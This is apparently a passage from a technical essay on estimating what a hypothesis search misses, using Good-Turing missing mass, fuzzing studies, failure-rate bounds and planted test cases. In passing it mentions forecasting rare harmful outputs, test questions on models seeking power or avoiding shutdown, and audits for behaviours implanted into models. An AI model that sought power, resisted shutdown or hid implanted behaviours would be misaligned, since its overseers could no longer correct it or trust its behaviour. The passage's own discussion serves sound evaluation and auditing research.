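If this result holds widely, researchers can often study neurons directly, without first training a sparse autoencoder. The result doesn't show that each neuron has only one function, so an agent that finds two explanations for a neuron still has to consider that both may be right.

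The agent can still fixate on a wrong explanation just as easily. The four-digit neuron responds to only one kind of input, and "years" is still the wrong explanation for it. Such a neuron may even make fixation more likely, because its strongest examples look so consistent that the agent sees no reason to doubt its first guess. Knowing what activates a neuron also doesn't explain its effect. OpenAI gives the example of a neuron that responds to full stops, which might make the model capitalise the next word or might help it count sentences.

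Cost also limits the search. *AnyBottle* (2026) calls MAIA impractical for thousands of features but affordable for a handful. The problem remains when studying neurons directly, because someone still has to choose which of GPT-2's 307,200 neurons to examine in more than one pass.

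## What a search can say about the hypotheses it never proposed

The log of a finished search records what the proposer tried, such as an agent's tests of the "years" explanation, and readers have to judge what the proposer missed. They may draw three different conclusions from the log, and each needs its own evidence.

| Conclusion | Evidence needed | What the search may still have missed |
|---|---|---|
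| The proposer has little new left to propose | Independent draws from an unchanged proposer, sorted into kinds | Anything this proposer rarely or never proposes |
| The search covered a listed space | A finite list and a record of the entries tried | Anything not on the list |
| The search missed no important hypothesis | A list that includes every important hypothesis, and a test that recognises each true one | Nothing, if both conditions hold |

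Outside small, well-defined problems, nobody can show that a list includes every important hypothesis. The other two conclusions are within reach.

### The chance that the next proposal is new

Missing mass is the probability that the next proposal from the same proposer is of a kind not seen before. Alan Turing and I. J. Good found a way to estimate it while working on German naval codes in the Second World War. The Good–Turing estimate divides the number of kinds seen exactly once, f₁, by the number of proposals so far, n.

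To see why this works, suppose that the proposer produces kind x with probability p, independently each time. The chance that x appears exactly once in n draws is np(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹. Adding this up over all kinds gives the expected value of f₁, and dividing by n gives

E[f₁]/n = Σ p(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹.

Each term on the right is also the chance that x is absent from n − 1 draws and then appears in the next one. The sum is therefore the expected missing mass after n − 1 draws, which exceeds the expected missing mass after n draws by at most 1/n. If a kind was seen exactly once, the draw that produced it would have been new had it come last.

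If 4,000 draws contain 40 kinds that appear only once, the estimated chance that the next draw is a new kind is 40/4,000, or 1%. The Fuzzing Book's *When To Stop Fuzzing* tests this estimate in a simulation with 17,576 possible code keys. After 2,000 draws the estimate was 40.1%, and 41.2% of the next 1,000 draws were keys absent from the first 2,000.

The guarantee is much looser than that result suggests. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) quotes a bound for any distribution, under which the error is at most 1/n + 2.42√(ln(4/γ)/n) with probability 1 − γ. For 4,000 draws and 95% confidence, the bound is 8 percentage points, so the true missing mass could be as high as 9%. The error is usually far smaller than the bound. In *How Much is Unseen Depends Chiefly on Information About the Seen*, Lee and Böhme (2024) reduce it further with an algorithm that searches for a better estimator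 for each sample, giving a mean squared error about 80% of Good–Turing's.

Missing mass doesn't give the number of missing kinds. A missing mass of 1% could consist of 100 kinds that each have a chance of one in 10,000, or of 10,000 kinds that each have a chance of one in a million. It also doesn't measure their importance, since the best idea could be among them.

The estimate also depends on what counts as a kind. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) applies Good–Turing to samples from language models and finds that the estimated chance of the next sample being a new kind stays near 100% when near-paraphrases count as different, while grouping samples into coarse clusters makes the space look nearly exhausted.

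### Hypotheses out of the proposer's reach

A missing-mass estimate of 1% means that the next hypothesis from the same proposer has an estimated 1% chance of being new. The estimate doesn't cover true hypotheses that this proposer can't generate. If an agent's guesses about a neuron all concern dates, the missing mass can fall to zero even if the agent never proposes "four-digit numbers".

In *NOVA*, Avestimehr, Duffy and Médard (2026) make this distinction using a mathematical model of a loop that generates candidates, checks them, stores the accepted ones and retrains the generator. They argue that Good–Turing measures diversity within one batch, but progress depends on the probability of proposing something both valid and new to the whole search. A batch can have a high missing mass because the generator produces many kinds of nonsense, or because it is repeating valid ideas from earlier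 batches.

They also prove that the loop will never find a hypothesis that has zero probability at the start, provided retraining never makes impossible outputs possible. Language models give almost any text some tiny probability, so the practical limit is what a model would propose within the available budget. In 4,000 draws, a hypothesis with a one-in-a-billion chance per draw will almost certainly not appear.

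### Why feedback breaks the estimate

The derivation assumes independent draws with fixed probabilities, and a hypothesis search loop usually has neither, because feedback changes which hypotheses the proposer is likely to generate. If feedback pushes the proposer towards a few kinds of hypothesis, recent rounds will have a low missing mass because the search has narrowed. If a success opens up a new line of ideas, an estimate of the missing mass made just before that success will be too low.

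Deduplication causes a different error. If a loop stores only proposals that differ from all earlier ones, every stored kind appears once and the estimate is 100%, even when the proposer has few new ideas left, so the log has to include the rejected repeats. An instruction to avoid earlier ideas, like the one Si and colleagues used for their 4,000 research ideas, also makes each draw depend on the previous ones. And if the prompt changes during the run, the pooled estimate describes a mixture of prompts that may never recur.

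Software testers have studied this problem for longer. A fuzzer is a program that feeds another program huge numbers of generated inputs to make it crash. In *STADS*, Böhme (2018) treats fuzzing like an ecological survey in which each path an input takes through the code is a species. He ran a popular fuzzer, AFL, on an image-processing library for a week.

| | After 12 hours | After 24 hours |
|---|---|---|
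| Inputs tried | 63.6 million | 124.8 million |
| Paths seen once | 447 | 95 |
| Chance that the next input takes a new path | 7 in a million | 0.8 in a million |
| Estimated share of reachable paths found | 77.6% | 97.9% |

No input crashed the library. A crash would have counted as a new species, so the estimated chance of a new path is also an upper limit on the chance that the next input causes a crash. Böhme limits this claim to inputs that AFL can generate from its starting files and its rules for changing them.

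The last row uses a formula that estimates the number of unseen paths as roughly f₁²/(2f₂), where f₂ is the number of paths seen twice. After 24 hours, the estimated total was about 5,200 paths, but AFL had found 5,392 by the end of the week. A forecast of the fuzzer's code coverage failed more clearly. Ten minutes into the run, the forecast for 15 minutes was 71.7%, but actual coverage was 83.3%. Böhme attributes the jump to AFL's use of feedback.

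AFL keeps inputs that reach new code and mutates them, so errors behind that code become easier to find as the run goes on. Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021), in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing*, call this adaptive bias. They found that the standard estimators substantially underestimate the risk in such a run, and that reaching a chosen level of safety might take orders of magnitude longer than estimated. They propose estimators that account for the bias.

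An error in the opposite direction occurs when one test can belong to many kinds. *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis* (Lee and Böhme, 2025) gives an example in which the hundredth test enters a new part of a program and raises the number of code elements seen once from 4 to 1,021. Dividing by the 100 tests gives 10.21, which can't be a probability. Lee and Böhme instead count the tests that contain at least one such element, which gives 3/100. In experiments on real software, this method's median error was a fifth of Good–Turing's. The same correction would suit research proposals that change several things at once.

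These corrections were designed for fuzzers, and a language model loop may change in other ways. When generating proposals takes little compute, a more direct check is to freeze the proposer, prompt and history at the end of the run and draw a fresh batch. If 6 of 300 independent draws are of kinds that never appeared in the run, the estimated missing mass is 2%. The run can use any amount of feedback, because only the fresh draws need to be independent. The estimate applies only to the frozen proposer.

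### When no test has failed

A similar calculation applies to rare failures. If each independent test fails with probability p, the chance that n tests in a row all pass is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

After 3,000 tests without a failure, a tester can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is at most 0.1%. At that rate, a million uses would still produce about 1,000 failures. The rule also applies to the fresh batch of 300 proposals. If none of them is new, the missing mass is at most 1%, with the same confidence.

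Correlated tests weaken the bound. Suppose the 3,000 tests are 30 scenarios, each in 100 different wordings. If the wording never affects the result, the tester has only 30 independent tests, and the bound rises from 0.1% to about 10%. If the wording has some effect, a common approximation for the effective number of independent tests divides the total by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of tests per scenario and ρ is the correlation between their results. With ρ = 0.1, the 3,000 tests count as about 275 independent tests, and the bound is 1.1%. So diversity collapse in the proposer can make a clean safety test much less informative without changing the number of tests.

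The bound also depends on the judge, and it doubles if the judge detects only half of the failures. It applies only to inputs like those in the test, so finding no failures on scripted attacks doesn't limit the failure rate on ordinary requests.

### Forecasting failures from near misses

A passed test is more informative if the tester measures how close it came to failing. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) do this by estimating the probability that a query produces a certain behaviour, such as instructions for making a dangerous chemical. They then use the ten riskiest queries in a small test to predict how risky the worst query in a much larger set will be.

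The forecast assumes that, among the riskiest queries, −log p follows a power law in the number of queries. If the riskiest query in a hundred has p = 10⁻⁶ and the riskiest in a thousand has p = 10⁻⁴, then −log p falls by a third, from 13.8 to 9.2 in natural logarithms. Two more tenfold increases in the number of queries, each lowering −log p by another third, bring it to 4.1, so the riskiest query in 100,000 should have a probability of about 1.7%.

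Risk can also build up when no single query is dangerous. If 100,000 queries each have a one in 100,000 chance of producing the behaviour, the chance that at least one does is 63%.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on 19 dangerous substances, using 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest risk among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value in 72% of cases and too low in 34%. A simpler method, which fitted a curve to all the queries instead of only the riskiest ones, was too low in 72%. The forecasts also worked fairly well for multiple-choice questions about seeking power or avoiding shutdown, though a model's answers may not match its actions.

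The method assumes that test queries and later queries come from the same distribution. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) points out that forecasts tend to be too low when real use includes a rare kind of input that the test lacks. It also shows that training can make a model's worst failures easier to forecast, with little or no loss of performance.

Other methods make rare failures more common during testing. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) creates an unsafe version of the model and corrects for the difference. If the unsafe version gives a harmful answer a thousand times as often as the original, each occurrence counts as a thousandth of a failure. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) estimates how often 12 models use extreme amounts of computing resources under a stated distribution of prompts. It notes that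 OpenAI's method of simulating real use becomes less informative for very rare events.

All these methods need someone to specify the behaviour first. They can estimate how often a model explains how to make chlorine gas, but not how many kinds of failure there are that nobody has thought to measure.

### Covering a list

A finite list allows a stronger guarantee. Suppose that a loop has M hypotheses on its list and reserves a share ε of its proposals for uniform random draws from it. Whatever the proposer does with the rest, each proposal has a chance of at least ε/M of being a given hypothesis. The probability that this hypothesis remains unproposed after n proposals is therefore at most

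(1 − ε/M)ⁿ.

With M = 1,000, ε = 0.1 and n = 30,000, this is about 5%. The result holds under feedback, and even if the proposer collapses completely, because the reserved draws don't depend on either.

Even with a 5% chance of missing each hypothesis, the loop may miss up to 50 of the 1,000 on average. *The Statistical Compass* (2026) gives the same formula for uniform sampling, where 3,000 draws from 1,000 equally likely types leave about 50 unseen. The loop would need about 99,000 proposals to have a 95% chance of proposing every hypothesis on the list. If the reserved tenth of the proposals instead went through the list in order, it would be certain to cover all 1,000 entries after 10,000 proposals.

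Open-ended hypotheses don't fit on such a list. Even a short list of parts can produce too many combinations. For example, 20 possible edits to a training script form 1,048,576 subsets, any of which might work. With a tenth of the proposals reserved, a search would need about 31 million proposals to reduce the chance of missing a given subset to 5%. At five minutes each on one processor, they would take about 300 years.

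Broad categories make the list shorter, but covering them all guarantees less. A search that tries one learning-rate change has covered the category "learning rate" without testing most of the hypotheses in it. A language model can write a longer list, but the list will probably leave out the ideas the model tends not to propose.

### Proposing and recognising

A search can also propose the right hypothesis and then reject it. If the evaluator accepts a true hypothesis only half the time, and repeated tests are independent, the chance of missing it rises from 5% to 22%. If the evaluator always makes the same mistake, more proposals don't help. The auditing agents that mistook evidence of a hidden behaviour for something else had this kind of problem.

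False acceptances become more serious as a search runs out of good ideas. In the model by Avestimehr and colleagues, the share of false hypotheses among newly accepted ones is approximately

δU / (rV + δU),

where U is the share of proposals that are false, V the share that are true and new, δ the chance of accepting a false one, and r the chance of accepting a true one. Suppose that U is 80%, δ is 1% and r is 100%. When 10% of proposals are true and new, about 7% of the new acceptances are false. When only 0.1% are, the figure rises to 89%, although the evaluator is exactly as accurate as before.

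### What the theorems guarantee

Avestimehr and colleagues prove that their loop will eventually find every valid hypothesis if five conditions hold, but they don't bound how long this takes. The number of valid hypotheses must be finite, the loop must keep every one it has found, and each undiscovered one must keep getting enough chances to appear. The evaluator must also accept true hypotheses with at least some fixed probability and never accept false ones.

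The condition about enough chances can fail when a loop retrains its proposer on accepted ideas. Suppose a good idea has a 1% chance of appearing in the first round, and reinforcing other ideas halves this chance every round. Over infinitely many rounds, the chances add up to only 2%, so the loop will probably never propose it. Avestimehr and colleagues show that pulling each new version of the proposer towards a fixed base distribution prevents this, because no idea's probability can then fall below a fixed fraction of its base value, though an idea that is extremely rare in the base distribution may stay extremely rare. The uniform draws from a list also help prevent ideas from disappearing in this way.

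Even then, new ideas take more and more proposals to find. If the probability of the kth most likely idea is proportional to 1/k², finding twice as many distinct ideas takes about four times as many proposals.

A quality-diversity search can fill every cell of its grid long before it finds the best solution in each one. In *Runtime Analysis of Quality Diversity Algorithms*, Bossek and Sudholt (2023) study strings of n zeros and ones, with one cell for each possible number of ones. Random changes to stored strings fill all the cells in an expected time of at most order n² log n, whatever the scoring rule. Finding the best string in every cell can take exponential time. With n = 100 there are only 101 cells, but the middle one contains about 10²⁹ strings, and the scores may not help the search find the best of them.

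*Quality-Diversity Algorithms Can Provably Be Helpful for Optimization* (2024) proves a more useful result for the set cover problem, where the goal is to cover all m elements using sets with the lowest total weight. MAP-Elites finds a solution with at most ln m + 1 times the minimum weight, in polynomial expected time. Its grid sorts solutions by how many elements they cover, which suits the problem well.

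Both proofs assume random changes that can turn any string into any other. A language model that edits programs may not satisfy this assumption. Gurkan and colleagues found that such a model's edits kept returning to earlier structures.

Any guarantee for novelty search covers only the differences that the chosen behaviour descriptor records. *Agent Spaces* (2021) makes this objection in a formal account of the method. In *BR-NS*, Salehi, Coninx and Doncieux (2021) describe another failure, in which the search cycles through behaviours without reaching new ones.

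Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, use "coverage" in another sense. They compare a trained model π̂ with a reference distribution π, such as the distribution of its training text, and define

Cov_N = P[π(y | x)/π̂(y | x) ≥ N],

where the answer y to a prompt x comes from π. This is the probability that a reference answer is at least N times less likely under the model, so a lower value is better. For example, if the reference gives a certain correct proof half the time and the model gives it once in 1,000 attempts, the ratio is 500. The proof then counts as poorly covered for N = 100 but not for N = 1,000.

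They prove that this quantity determines, up to constant factors, how far the best of about N attempts falls short of a good reference policy, and that ordinary training to predict the next token tends to reduce it. The training result assumes that some model in the class being trained can match the training distribution exactly. To apply it to a particular task, they also assume that good answers already have a reasonable probability in that distribution, which may not be true of a new scientific hypothesis. Users generally can't measure this kind of coverage, because the true probabilities in the training distribution are unknown.

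### Planting hypotheses with known answers

A more practical way to estimate what a search misses is to plant hypotheses known to be true and count how many it finds. For example, an engineer could put 20 different faults into a training script and check which ones the agent finds. If it finds all 20, the 3/n rule gives a miss rate of at most about 15% for similar faults. If it finds 18, the estimated miss rate is 10%, with a 95% confidence interval from 1% to 32%.

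Sensitivity determines how much a negative result should change someone's mind. Suppose that an auditor thinks there is a 30% chance that a model has a hidden behaviour, and that the audit never raises false alarms. If the audit detects 90% of such behaviours, finding nothing lowers the probability to 4%. If it detects 35.5%, the success rate of the default agent in AuditBench, finding nothing lowers the probability only to 22%.

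The planted cases have to resemble the ones that matter. In AuditBench, success depended heavily on how the researchers had implanted the behaviour. A single average would hide such differences, so it is better to plant several types of case at several levels of difficulty and report each result separately.

Researchers can also test the statistical estimates on cases where the true answer is known. In *Evaluating Impact of Coverage Feedback on Estimators for Maximum Reachability in Fuzzing*, Attanayake, Liyanage and colleagues (2026) plan to generate artificial programs with a known amount of reachable code. They will use these programs to test whether estimates become reliable once the number of elements seen once equals the number seen twice. A similar test for language models could start with a proposer whose full set of possible ideas is known, then add feedback and measure the error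 in the estimates.

### What to disclose

A report on a search should let readers work out which of the three conclusions the search supports. The table lists the main items to include, with figures from an invented search for improvements to a training script.

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Proposer, prompts and any changes to them | One model; new prompt after round 120 |
| All proposals, including rejected repeats | 4,000, of which 2,900 were repeats |
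| Definition of a kind, and when the team fixed it | 60 categories, fixed before the run |
| Fresh draws from the final proposer | 300, none of a new kind |
| Coverage of the list, and tests per entry | 52 of 60 categories, usually three tests each |
| Evaluator's results on known cases | Accepted 45 of 50 real improvements and 2 of 50 false ones |
| Planted improvements found | 9 of 10 simple ones, 3 of 10 that needed two edits at once |

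The fresh draws suggest that this proposer, with its final prompt and history, has at most a 1% chance of producing a new kind of idea. But it stopped producing new kinds with eight listed categories still untried. The planted cases show that the search is poor at finding improvements that need two edits, so its failure to find more of them is weak evidence that no more exist.
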